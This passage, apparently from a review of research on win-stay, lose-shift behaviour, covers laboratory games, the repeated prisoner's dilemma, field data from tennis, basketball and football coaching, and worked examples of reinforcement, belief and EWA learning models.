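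The experiments with patterned opponents fit the second view better. People quickly learned to shift after wins, and they learned to stay after losses at least as well as they learned to upgrade. Those who failed to find a pattern did not revert to win-stay, lose-shift. Zhang, Huynh and Dyson also found no sign that people chose faster when they followed win-stay, lose-shift than when they did the opposite, although a reflex should be quicker than the response that overrides it.

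Besides following reflexes, people may fail against complex patterns because they don't think of the right rule. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, built a language-model agent that performed much like the students against most of the seven patterned programs. When they gave it a description of the opponent's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven. If people are limited in the same way, their main difficulty is finding the rule rather than acting on it.

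Other evidence favors reflexes as the explanation. Sundvall and Dyson cite simulated slot-machine games in which people continued to follow win-stay, lose-shift even though it lowered their rewards. In the experiments with a second task, counting backwards also made people shift more after losses. Distraction cannot release an impulse in someone who has simply replaced one guess with another, though it might make the new guess harder to remember.

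The experiments in this section can't rule out that players still had the impulse to shift after losing but suppressed it, because the players had no second task. A player who suppresses this impulse can make the same choices as one who no longer has it. An experimenter could test for suppression by teaching people to beat an opponent against which they should stay after losing, then having them count backwards while they play. If they began to shift after losses again but still replied correctly after wins, that would be evidence that they had been suppressing the impulse. If their replies became equally unreliable after every result, they more likely had trouble remembering the pattern.

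## Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who follows win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after any round in which both players defected. An early experiment with students seemed to show that most people play much like this. In later, larger experiments, however, people rarely cooperated after mutual defection.

### Which rounds tell the strategies apart

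Experimenters usually compare win-stay, lose-shift with tit-for-tat and *grim*, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The table shows the player's next move under each strategy and their points from the last round, based on the payoffs used earlier.

| Previous round | Points | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
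| Both cooperated | 3 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 0 | defect | defect | defect |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 5 | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Both defected | 1 | cooperate | defect | defect |

Tit-for-tat, grim and win-stay, lose-shift differ only after rounds in which the player defected. Only a tit-for-tat player cooperates after defecting against a cooperator, and only a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates after mutual defection. An experimenter can therefore distinguish win-stay, lose-shift from grim only by watching what people do after mutual defection. Two partners who cooperate in every round could be following any of the three strategies, or cooperating unconditionally.

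Win-stay, lose-shift can produce the same choices as grim if the player's aspiration level is low. A player with an aspiration level of 0.5 is satisfied with the payoff from mutual defection, and so repeats every move except a cooperation that earned 0. These are the choices in the grim column. Someone who keeps defecting after mutual defection isn't following the standard version of win-stay, lose-shift, but may still be repeating moves that earn enough to satisfy them.

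### The early evidence for Pavlov

Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, classed 70% of their players as Pavlov-like (win-stay, lose-shift). The other 30% played more like generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections. The shares were the same whether partners moved simultaneously or took turns, although in theory Pavlov recovers well from mistakes only when partners move simultaneously.

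According to Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, the players were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern who played for money and didn't know the theory of the game. They took several previous rounds into account instead of applying either strategy mechanically, and did better than they would have with the plain version of either one.

Frozen Evolution illustrates the difference between the two groups with rounds in which one player defected and the other cooperated. After such a round, the defector defects again if they play Pavlov and cooperates if they play generous tit-for-tat. But a player who uses grim or always defects would also defect again. Every player was placed in one of the two groups, so anyone who used grim was most likely counted as Pavlov-like.

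### What people do after each kind of round

Economists have since run much larger experiments, in which people play a series of games with changing partners. After each round the game continues with a fixed probability, so nobody knows which round will be the last. *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2022) combines data from 12 of these experiments, with more than 1,900 people and almost 145,000 choices. The table shows how often people cooperated after each kind of round.

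| Previous round | First half of session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 32.2% | 37.6% |
| Both defected | 6.5% | 3.9% |

In three of the four rows, people mostly did what a win-stay, lose-shift player would do. In the second half, they repeated their move after 97% of rounds of mutual cooperation and after 62% of rounds in which they had exploited a cooperator. They changed it after 67% of rounds in which their partner had exploited them. But they changed it after only 4% of rounds of mutual defection, when a win-stay, lose-shift player would change every time. People cooperated after between 1% and 12% of rounds of mutual defection in 11 of the 12 experiments, and after over 30% in the other.

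These figures may help explain the 1996 result. People who usually defect again after exploiting someone look like Pavlov players unless the researcher also checks what they do after mutual defection.

Persistent defectors could be lowering the rate in the last row, because they spend most of their time in mutual defection and so contribute most of the choices counted there. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) reduces this problem by calculating a rate for each person and then averaging across people. Its data cover 748 people in 18 versions of the game. Among people with at least three rounds that followed mutual defection, average cooperation in those rounds ranged from 0.3% to 12.3%, and was below 4% in 12 versions. A person who followed win-stay, lose-shift without mistakes would have a rate of 100%, so such people made up at most about 12% of those counted in any version,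 and less than 4% in most.

Breitmoser calls the pattern *semi-grim*. A semi-grim player nearly always cooperates after mutual cooperation, nearly always defects after mutual defection, and cooperates about 30% of the time when only one player cooperated. Surprisingly, it hardly mattered which player had cooperated. Tit-for-tat players would cooperate after exploiting someone and defect after being exploited, but Breitmoser found a reliable difference between the cooperation rates in these two situations in only one of the 18 versions. In the larger set of experiments, cooperation in the second half was 5 percentage points more common after exploiting someone than after being exploited, which is the direction tit-for-tat predicts.

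### Estimating how many people use each strategy

A cooperation rate of 30% could come from people who each choose unpredictably, or from a mixture of people with different fixed strategies. To find out which, researchers usually fit a *mixture model*. They list candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them, apart from occasional mistakes. They then find the share of people using each strategy, and the rate of mistakes, that make the observed choices most probable.

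Suppose that people make mistakes on one move in ten, and nine of a person's ten choices match tit-for-tat while six match win-stay, lose-shift. These choices have a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 3.9%, under tit-for-tat, and 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or 0.005%, under win-stay, lose-shift. They are 729 times as probable under tit-for-tat, so this person adds almost nothing to the estimated share of win-stay, lose-shift.

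Studies that use fixed strategies typically find that most people follow permanent defection, tit-for-tat or grim, with about 20% to 30% following each. Breitmoser notes that win-stay, lose-shift was generally not significant in the estimates by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber or in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. In their review *Direct reciprocity among humans*, Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) likewise conclude that experiments give the strategy little support.

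The estimated share of players using each strategy depends on which strategies the researchers list. If they list only permanent defection and tit-for-tat, the model will assign everyone to one of the two, even if nobody follows either. When they leave out a popular strategy, most of its share goes to the most similar one on the list. A semi-grim player's choices after mixed rounds will look forgiving in one game and unforgiving in the next. Breitmoser suggests this variation is why some estimates include strategies with longer memories, such as defecting only after two defections in a row.

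Researchers can avoid relying on a list of strategies by measuring each person's cooperation rates and grouping similar people, but in small samples this method finds groups that don't exist. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times. The method always found at least three kinds of coin, including one that landed heads about 15% of the time and another that landed heads about 85% of the time.

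Another method is to ask people for a complete plan, which a computer then carries out. In an experiment by Romero and Rosokha that Backhaus and Breitmoser discuss, people set a probability of cooperating for the round after each possible outcome and committed to it for 20 games. These plans were less forgiving than ordinary play. After being exploited, people planned to cooperate 17% of the time, compared with 35% when they chose round by round. After mutual defection, the rates were almost the same, 14% in the plans and 13% in round-by-round choices, so win-stay, lose-shift was no more visible in people's plans than in their choices.

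### Fixed strategies or unpredictable choices

Backhaus and Breitmoser tried 1,046 combinations of fixed strategies and allowed people to switch strategies between games. A model with only three types of people fitted the choices better. In this model, defectors almost always defect. Strong and cautious cooperators both play semi-grim and differ mainly in how likely they are to cooperate in the first round.

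A simpler check also counts against fixed strategies. Tit-for-tat, grim, permanent defection and win-stay, lose-shift all require a player to defect after being exploited. In the second half of the sessions, 448 people were exploited at least five times, but only 141 of them departed reliably from a 50–50 mix of cooperation and defection in the next round. The test is weak for people who were exploited only a few times. Someone exploited exactly five times had to respond the same way every time to be counted among the 141, and a person who defects 90% of the time would do that only 59% of the time.

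A strong argument for fixed strategies is that five of them exactly match 84% of play in games longer than one round, without allowing for mistakes, if people may change strategy between games. The five are always defecting, always cooperating, grim, tit-for-tat, and a version of tit-for-tat that starts with defection. Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that the match can only be seen afterwards, because nobody can predict which strategy a person will use next.

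Exact matches are also easy to get by chance in short games, and these games lasted about three rounds on average. Someone choosing at random would match at least one of the five strategies in 75% of two-round games and 47% of three-round games. The five strategies still account for 79% of play in games longer than two rounds, so chance doesn't explain all the matches. The dispute matters little for win-stay, lose-shift, which is neither one of the five strategies nor one of Backhaus and Breitmoser's three types.

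Short games make win-stay, lose-shift harder to detect. A player who starts by cooperating makes the same second move under win-stay, lose-shift, tit-for-tat and grim. That player's moves under win-stay, lose-shift and grim can first differ in the third round, and only if both players defected in the second.

### Partners, payoffs and mistakes

People's choices depend heavily on their partner, which is a problem for experiments with pre-programmed partners. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, 30 people played against extortionate programs, designed to earn more than their partner, and 30 against generous ones. Although the two kinds of program gave people similar incentives to cooperate, people cooperated 34% of the time with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. The gap widened between the first ten rounds and the last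 ten, as cooperation rose from 53% to 76% with generous programs but only from 30% to 40% with extortionate ones.

Win-stay, lose-shift can also be a bad choice against a programmed opponent. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots they knew would use grim. Once anyone has defected, such a robot defects in every later round, so a person who goes back to cooperating earns 0 in that round and gains nothing from it later. If someone didn't return to cooperating with the robot, that would be little evidence of how they treat other people.

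Even with a human partner, win-stay, lose-shift can't sustain cooperation under some payoffs. If two players both follow it, a player who defects once gains T − R in that round and loses R − P in the next one, if the game continues. Defecting therefore increases the player's total payoff unless the probability of another round is at least (T − R)/(R − P). When T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 1, so the strategy can't sustain cooperation in any game that might end. Grim can sustain it when the probability is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 0.5, because the punishment lasts longer. Breitmoser found that people began to cooperate regularly when the probability reached about (T + P − S − R)/(T − S), which is 0.6 here.

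According to the first formula, the probability of another round was too low for win-stay, lose-shift in ten of Breitmoser's 18 versions, exactly at the threshold in two, and above it in six. But even in those six, average cooperation after mutual defection ranged from only 0.6% to 10.3%, so unsuitable payoffs can't be the main reason why the strategy is rare.

Mistakes should favor win-stay, lose-shift, because players who use it recover from them quickly. Some experimenters have introduced mistakes by reversing a small share of people's choices at random. Rossetti and Hilbe report that players became more lenient, but not in the way the theory predicts. In the experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, players tended to treat a first defection as an error and began to defect only after several. They forgave the partner straight away, whereas two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation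 only after both have defected. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that this mutual defection makes it hard for people to understand what a partner using the strategy intends.

Experiments with a known last round don't support win-stay, lose-shift either. Many people cooperate until shortly before the end, but if their partner defects before then, they defect in every remaining round.

### Learning from one game to the next

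Experience changes how people begin a game more than how they respond within it. In the combined data, cooperation rates after each kind of round changed by about 5 percentage points or less between the first and second halves of a session. Opening moves varied much more between versions of the game. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation can't be sustained in equilibrium, people cooperate less as they play more games, until few cooperate at all.

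People also respond to how the last game went. Across the experiments, people were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game, usually with a new partner, if their previous partner had cooperated in the first round. They were another 6 points more likely to do so if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five.

The 12-point figure fits more naturally with people learning what to expect from others than with win-stay, lose-shift applied to whole games. Under win-stay, a person who opened with defection against a cooperator should open with defection again, because it earned the highest payoff in that round. Someone who was learning about other people would instead become more willing to cooperate, whatever their own opening move had been. The figure can't settle the matter because it combines people who opened with cooperation and people who opened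 with defection. Backhaus and Breitmoser also cite Fudenberg and Karreskog, who stress the importance of the opening move and find semi-grim strategies useful for predicting play.

In the published version of their paper, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2026) again find defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Changing the payoffs or the chance of another round mainly changes how many people belong to each type. Both types of cooperator keep responding to the previous round in much the same way, largely regardless of what they could expect to earn by responding differently.

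## Records of play outside the laboratory

Most experiments give players a few hundred rounds and little to gain by winning. Online games and professional sports provide records of people who have played far more or have much more at stake. But nobody assigns their opponents or results at random, so it is harder to tell whether players are responding to a win itself or to something that goes with winning.

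### Rock-paper-scissors on Facebook

Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, analyzed 2.6 million matches of rock-paper-scissors played from May to August 2007 on Roshambull, a Facebook game that 340,213 people tried in its first three months. The first player to win two throws won the match, and players competed only for prestige points. The median player took part in five matches, but 7,758 people played at least 100 usable matches.

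Before each match, players saw a "scouting sheet" about their opponent. It showed how often the opponent had chosen each move, overall and on the first throw of a match, and listed every throw from their last five matches. Players did not see their own record. Batzilis and colleagues analyzed only first throws, because later ones could also be responses to earlier throws in the same match.

Players used the sheet, choosing paper 46.6% of the time against opponents who had opened with rock in more than 42% of their matches and 27.1% of the time against those who had done so in less than 25%. Tests of individual experienced players found that 47% responded reliably to their opponents' records. Yet 82% of experienced players chose the three moves in proportions that did not differ reliably from equal thirds.

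More experienced players responded more strongly to an opponent's past choices. When an opponent's past share of scissors was 17.6 percentage points higher, people who never reached 100 matches were 4.2 points more likely to choose rock. People who did reach 100 matches were 6.9 points more likely to choose rock before that milestone and 9.4 points more likely afterwards. About half of the difference between the least and most experienced groups was therefore present before the milestone, and may reflect who kept playing rather than what they learned.

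Using the sheet also made players predictable. Batzilis and colleagues estimated these responses from half of the data and tested them on the other half, where an opponent who exploited them would have gained 14.3 net wins per hundred throws. Exploiting the average responses to wins, draws and losses in the experiments with random computers would gain about 9. Real opponents did not exploit this predictability, probably because they would have had to remember their own records to know what the other player was seeing.

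Batzilis and colleagues also fitted a level-k model, in which level 0 meant ignoring the opponent's record and level 1 meant making the best reply to it. They estimated that players used level 0 for 74% of throws, level 1 for 18.5% and level 2 for 7.7%. A player who always used level 2 would have won 42.7% of throws and lost 27.7%. Level 0 would also include most throws based on a habit such as win-stay, lose-shift, so its large share doesn't show that people chose at random.

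The analysis doesn't estimate how players responded to their own last win or loss, but it does include the first throw of each player's previous match. People who never reached 100 matches were 1.7 percentage points more likely to open with rock if they had opened the previous match with rock rather than paper. People who had already played 100 matches were 1.2 points less likely to open with rock in the same comparison.

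Such small differences don't rule out a strong response to results. A player who stays after 43% of wins, 33% of draws and 23% of losses has an outcome dependence of 20 points, but repeats a third of all moves if the three results are equally common. Someone who looked only at the previous throw, and not its result, would learn nothing about this player's habit.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

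In tennis, the server chooses where to aim and the receiver tries to anticipate the choice, much as in matching pennies. The main options are wide (towards the sideline) and "down the T" (towards the middle of the court), though servers sometimes aim at the receiver's body. Players serve alternately from the right and left sides of the court, so researchers usually compare each serve with the last one from the same side.

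Walker and Wooders (2001) studied 40 sequences of serves from ten professional matches. Servers won about equally often whichever direction they served, as equilibrium predicts, but they changed direction more often than random play would produce. Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007) did not find this in a similar sample. Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches*, calculates that two studies of this size had roughly a 50% chance of reaching opposite conclusions.

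Spiliopoulos therefore used a much larger sample of 143,743 serves by 391 men. When serving from the right side of the court, they served left 46.1% of the time after a serve to the left and 51.3% after a serve to the right. From the left side, the figures were 51% and 57%.

Part of each gap comes from the method of averaging. The sequences averaged about 33 serves. In a sequence of that length, setting aside a left serve leaves one fewer left serve among the other 32 than setting aside a right serve does. Averaging many such sequences would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points even if every serve were random. The gaps of 5 and 6 points therefore suggest a real tendency of only 2 or 3 points.

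Spiliopoulos's main test avoids this problem by comparing the number of runs (unbroken series of serves in one direction) with the number expected by chance. On average, players had 5.6% more runs than expected, so they changed direction too often. Players who had been ranked first or second in the world tended to change too rarely, although Rafael Nadal was an exception. Roger Federer had 10.7% fewer runs than expected, or about 3.5 fewer per match, which an opponent would struggle to notice.

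Fatigue and changes in opposition don't appear to explain these patterns. Spiliopoulos found that a player's departures from randomness weren't systematically related to the length or closeness of the match or to the opponent's ranking. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that higher-ranked players were closer to equilibrium.

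A server may also have a good reason to take the last serve into account. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, suggest that "muscle memory" could make a serve more accurate when a player aims at the same place again, or could help the receiver return it. In either case, the best choice depends on the previous serve, so even equilibrium play would show a pattern. But they found that most leading players could win more often by choosing different directions, so muscle memory does not make their play optimal.

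All these patterns concern the direction of the previous serve, not whether the server won the point. Spiliopoulos, in *It's not all about the aces!*, examined both for ten leading women. Winning or losing the previous point made almost no difference to where Angelique Kerber served next, but it made a 29-point difference for Simona Halep on one side of the court. The article gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it ranks players by the size of the difference without giving its direction.

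If those figures compare how often each player served wide after winning and after losing a point, they could also fail to show win-stay, lose-shift. Suppose a server aims wide half the time, wins equally often in both directions, and always repeats her direction after winning a point and changes it after losing one. She will still serve wide after half of her wins and half of her losses. To detect the habit, a researcher must compare each serve with both the direction and the result of the previous one.

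In *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning*, Zhu and Naikar (2026) used programs to predict whether a first serve would go wide, to the body or down the T. The winner of the previous point was one of more than a dozen inputs. The programs were right about 49% of the time for men and 44% for women, well above the one third expected from random guessing. These figures don't show that the last result helped, because a program that always guessed wide would be right 49% of the time against a player who served wide that often.

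The result of the last point may also indicate how well someone is playing. *Hot Racquet or Not?* (2020) looked for such momentum in matches at the Grand Slams, the four most important tennis tournaments of the year. It reports that servers had better odds of winning a point if they had won the previous one, with weaker effects from the two points before that. But good form could help a player serve well in either direction, so it wouldn't by itself justify serving in the same direction again.

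Penalty kicks in soccer resemble matching pennies even more closely, but they are poorly suited to studying responses to the last result because, as Spiliopoulos notes, individual players take few penalties, often with long gaps between them. Anderson and colleagues describe the evidence for equilibrium play in penalties as strong. They say the opposite about play calls on first down in American football, the first of a team's four attempts to advance ten yards, and about where baseball pitchers aim.

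### Three-point shots in basketball

Basketball players can shoot from close range for two points or from behind an arc for three. Neiman and Loewenstein (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in professional basketball players*, tested whether the result of one shot affects which kind a player tries next. They analyzed more than 215,000 shots over two seasons by 291 men in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 41 women in its counterpart, the WNBA. The table compares their results with two of the experiments.

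| Choice | Repeated after success | Repeated after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point shot, NBA | 41% | 30% | 11 points |
| Three-point shot, WNBA | 41% | 34% | 7 points |
| Two-point shot, both leagues | 66% | 66% | 0 points |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a random computer (Forder and Dyson) | 36% | 22% | 14 points |
| Matching pennies between students (Eliaz and Rubinstein's guessers) | 61% | 53% | 8 points |

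The professional basketball players responded to the result of a single three-point shot about as strongly as people in the laboratory responded to a single result. After a two-point shot, the professionals attempted a three 34% of the time, whether or not they had scored. They attempted a three about 7 percentage points more often than that after making one, and about 4 points less often after missing one.

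Players vary widely around these averages. The NBA's most valuable player of the 2007–08 season attempted another three after 53% of his made threes but only 14% of his misses. Among 92 players with enough shots in both seasons, the strength of the response in one season correlated at 0.43 with its strength in the next. Their three-point accuracy was about as stable, with a correlation of 0.41.

Neiman and Loewenstein found that players made 35.7% of their three-point shots after a successful three and 37.8% after a miss, so a success was not a good reason to attempt another. Their teams earned an average of 1.27 points from a three after a success and 1.34 after a miss, including points scored after recovering a missed shot. Players who responded more strongly to the result of their last three also tended to shoot threes less accurately and earn fewer points from them.

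Opponents' tactics can't easily explain why players shoot more threes after scoring one. Defenders would presumably guard a successful shooter more closely, which should reduce the number of attempts. Coaches' instructions don't seem to explain it either, because players on the same team were no more alike in their responses than players on different teams. The effect also lasted for about six shots, so it doesn't depend only on where a player was standing after a miss.

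Closer defense could, however, explain why players became less accurate after a success, so lower accuracy alone doesn't prove that they were wrong to shoot again. If defenders left other players to guard the shooter, the shooter's teammates should have found it easier to score. The teammates made 36.6% of their three-point shots after the shooter's success and 34.9% after a miss, but the difference was not statistically significant.

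A large change in behavior can also have little effect on scoring. Players attempted threes at a 64% higher rate per minute after making one, but their accuracy was only 6% lower in relative terms. Neiman and Loewenstein suggest that shooting more often reduces scoring only slightly because defenders play close to equilibrium.

### Coaches after narrow wins and losses

Coaches choose strategies for whole games instead of single moves. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) studied 5,661 professional American football games over 25 seasons. They compared the share of plays on which each team chose to pass the ball instead of running with it to the team's share in the following game. The two shares matched more than twice as strongly after wins as after losses.

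Changing a plan after losing can be sensible, because a heavy defeat is evidence that the plan doesn't work. The researchers compared narrow wins with narrow losses to separate this evidence from the effect of losing itself. A team that wins by one point and a team that loses by one have usually performed almost equally well, so they have almost the same evidence about their plans. If coaches responded only to performance, the chance of a change would fall smoothly as the final margin improved. A sudden drop between a one-point loss and a one-point win would show that the result itself had an effect.

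Lefgren and colleagues formalize the argument with a coach who must choose between two plans, only one of which suits the team. The team's average margin is h with the right plan and l with the wrong one, and σ is the standard deviation of the margin, a measure of how much it varies by chance. If μ is the coach's initial probability that the current plan is right, the coach should change it only when the margin falls below

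(h + l)/2 + [σ²/(h − l)] · ln[(1 − μ)/μ]

Suppose a team wins by an average of 3 points with the right plan and loses by an average of 3 with the wrong one, and the standard deviation of the margin is 12 points. A coach who is 55% sure of the current plan should keep it unless the team loses by at least 5 points. A coach who is 70% sure should keep it unless the team loses by at least 21. Neither coach should keep the plan after a one-point win but drop it after a one-point loss.

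In the model, a coach with *outcome bias* counts the win or loss as extra evidence, although the margin already contains that information. For the coach who is 55% sure, a one-point win should raise confidence to 56%, and a one-point loss should lower it to 54%. If the coach gives the result an extra weight of 1.3, the figures become 62% and 47%, so the coach keeps the plan after the win but changes it after the loss.

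Football coaches kept their passing strategies more stable after narrow wins than after narrow losses. They responded as much to expected results as to surprising ones, although an expected loss provides little new information. They also changed their attacking strategy in response to how well the defense had played. The bias was weaker among strong teams.

The 2015 version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* applied the method to professional basketball, measuring changes to the five players who start a game. Price writes in *The Blame Game*, in Behavioral Scientist, that in data from more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting players after a close loss than after a close win. Meier, Flepp and Franck reproduced the sudden difference between narrow wins and losses in *Replication* (2023).

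The 17% is a relative increase, so it can't be compared directly with the differences in the table. If coaches changed their starters after 25% of close wins, for example, they would change them after about 29% of close losses, a difference of 4 percentage points. That is smaller than the outcome dependence of 12 to 14 points in rock-paper-scissors, but the laboratory figure isn't adjusted for how well a person played, because no move is better than another against a random computer.

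Lefgren and colleagues describe a closer laboratory comparison, an investment experiment by Ratner and Herbst. Students chose between two investments after learning that one had a clearly higher average return. Most chose that one. When they chose again, 23% of those who had received a poor return switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% after a good return. This 21-percentage-point gap is larger than the illustrative one for coaches, but the students were responding to good and bad returns in general, not to narrowly different ones.

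Free throws provide another test, because the defending team can't interfere with them. Dawn's *Sometimes you win, sometimes you lose* (2014) reports that when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were half a percentage point more likely to change their starters for the next game. The effect was small, but the opponents' luck contained no information about those starters.

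The researchers estimate that hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team per season, according to BYU News, which their university publishes. This estimate requires more assumptions than the comparison of narrow results, because the researchers have to work out how a team would have done without its coach's changes.

The narrow-margin method shows that losing affects a coach's decision, but it doesn't show that the coach misjudged the plan. In other research, Lefgren and Platt found that football teams were much more likely to fire coaches who won fewer games. A coach who expects the owners to judge by results may change the team after a narrow loss to be seen responding, even while believing the original plan was right.

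## Learning models fitted to players' choices

The stay and shift rates in the earlier experiments depend mainly on the previous round. A learning model can use a player's whole history to give a probability for each possible next move. Researchers adjust the model's parameters (its numerical settings) until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. They then compare the model with others to find out whether players react only to the last result, remember how well each move has paid, or keep track of what the opponent does.

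### Four models and one short history

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies earns 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss, and has played three rounds:

| Round | Matcher | Mismatcher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | tails | win |
| 2 | heads | tails | loss |
| 3 | heads | heads | win |

The simplest model is win-stay, lose-shift, except that the player sometimes departs from the rule. It has two parameters, the probability of staying after a win and the probability of shifting after a loss. If these are 0.55 and 0.65, the matcher, who has just won with heads, plays heads again in round 4 with probability 0.55, whatever happened in rounds 1 and 2.

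With three moves, the model also needs probabilities for upgrading and downgrading. *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* describes a version that estimates them as the game goes on, adding 0.5 to the count of each response and 1.5 to the total, and gradually discounting older rounds. In the invented rock-paper-scissors game used earlier, the player had stayed after three of four wins and never downgraded. Without discounting, the estimated probability of staying after the next win is 3.5/5.5, or 64%, and of downgrading 0.5/5.5, or 9%. The added halves give a response that hasn't happened yet a probability above zero.

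Reinforcement learning gives each move a value and updates it whenever the player uses that move:

new value = old value + α × (payoff − old value)

The learning rate, α, is between 0 and 1 and determines how far the value moves towards the latest payoff. Suppose both values start at 0.5 and α is 0.2. The win in round 1 raises the value of tails to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. The loss in round 2 lowers the value of heads to 0.40, and the win in round 3 raises it to 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52. Tails still has the higher value, although the player has just won with heads.

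A formula called *softmax* turns the values into probabilities. With two moves, it is

P(heads) = 1/(1 + e^(−β × (value of heads − value of tails)))

The parameter β measures how sensitive the player is to the difference in value between the two moves. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and at a very high β the player almost always picks the move with the higher value. With β = 3, the matcher plays heads with probability 1/(1 + e^0.24), or 0.44.

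In belief learning, the player estimates the opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves. Nyarko and Schotter (2000), in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, give the usual formula, in which the last round has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on:

belief in heads = total weight of rounds in which the opponent showed heads / total weight of all rounds

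If γ = 1, all rounds count equally, and the model is what economists call fictitious play. The mismatcher has shown heads once in three rounds, so the matcher expects heads with probability 1/3. Playing heads should therefore earn the matcher 0.33 points on average and playing tails 0.67, and softmax with β = 3 gives a 0.27 probability that the matcher plays heads. If γ = 0.5, the latest round, in which the mismatcher showed heads, counts for more than the other two together, and that probability rises to 0.61.

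Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined reinforcement and belief learning in one model, usually shortened to EWA. Each move has an *attraction*, A, which the player updates after every round using both the payoff received and the payoffs that other moves would have earned. N measures the amount of past experience:

N(t) = ρ × N(t − 1) + 1

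A(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × A(t − 1) + w × payoff] / N(t)

The weight w is 1 for the move the player chose and δ for a move the player could have chosen. Two other parameters, φ and ρ, discount old attractions and old experience. To keep the arithmetic simple, let φ = ρ = 1 and δ = 0.5, and let N start at zero:

| After round | N | Attraction of heads | Attraction of tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
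| 2 | 2 | (1 × 0 + 0)/2 = 0 | (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1)/2 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | (2 × 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33 | (2 × 0.75 + 0)/3 = 0.50 |

In round 2 the matcher lost with heads but would have earned 1 point with tails, so tails gains half a point. Softmax with β = 3 gives heads a probability of 0.38 in round 4.

If δ = 1 and φ = ρ, the attractions equal the expected payoffs in belief learning, with φ replacing γ. If δ = 0, ρ = 0 and N starts at 1, each attraction is a running total of the payoffs that the move has earned. This is a form of reinforcement learning, but it differs slightly from the one above because totals can keep growing, while values based on a learning rate stay within the range of the payoffs.

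### Where the models overlap

Reinforcement learning with a high learning rate looks much like win-stay, lose-shift. If both values start at 0.5 and β is 3, a player with a learning rate of 0.1 repeats a winning first move 54% of the time, compared with 79% for a player with a learning rate of 0.9. The two players shift after a first-round loss at the same rates.

Even a learning rate of 1 does not reproduce win-stay, lose-shift exactly. A player who loses with heads, shifts to tails and loses again values both moves at 0 and so chooses at random, whereas lose-shift requires a return to heads. The model matches the rule exactly if the player also updates the unused move with the payoff it would have earned. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* makes this point about a model in which only the latest outcome matters, which follows the rule strictly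 if the player never explores.

Researchers can separate the two models by looking at streaks. In reinforcement learning, a player is more likely to stay after two wins in a row with the same move than after one, whereas in the two-parameter model the second win makes no difference. With a learning rate of 0.2 in the example above, the probability of staying rises from 57% to 63%, but with a learning rate of 0.9 it rises only from 79% to 82%, which a researcher could easily miss. *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* reports this test on rats. The rats stayed more often after two wins, as reinforcement learning predicts, but their shifting after losses did not fit the model.

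In matching pennies, belief learning with γ = 0 also gives the same choices as win-stay, lose-shift, because the player always chooses the best reply to the opponent's last move.

Reinforcement and belief learning can be impossible to tell apart in matching pennies. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and both models add up payoffs and discount older rounds at the same rate. After a win with heads, a reinforcement learner adds 1 to the total for heads, and a belief learner also subtracts 1 from the total for tails, which would have lost. After a loss with heads, the reinforcement learner subtracts 1 from heads, and the belief learner also adds 1 to tails. Softmax depends only on the gap between the two totals, and the belief learner's gap is always twice as large. A belief learner with half the β therefore has the same choice probabilities in every round, so no record of choices could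 distinguish the two.

When a loss is worth 0, the models differ only in how players respond to losing. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, work out EWA for a version of matching pennies that pays 4 for a win and 0 for a loss. Their formula implies that each round makes the side the opponent showed more attractive to the matcher, with full weight after a win and a weight of δ after a loss. In this game, δ is therefore the strength of lose-shift relative to win-stay. A player who responded more strongly to losses than to wins would need a δ above 1, although Camerer and Ho introduced the parameter to measure how much people think about payoffs they missed.

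Whether a loss counts as 0 or −1 depends partly on how the player feels about it. An experimenter may pay nothing for a loss, but the player may still treat it as a setback.

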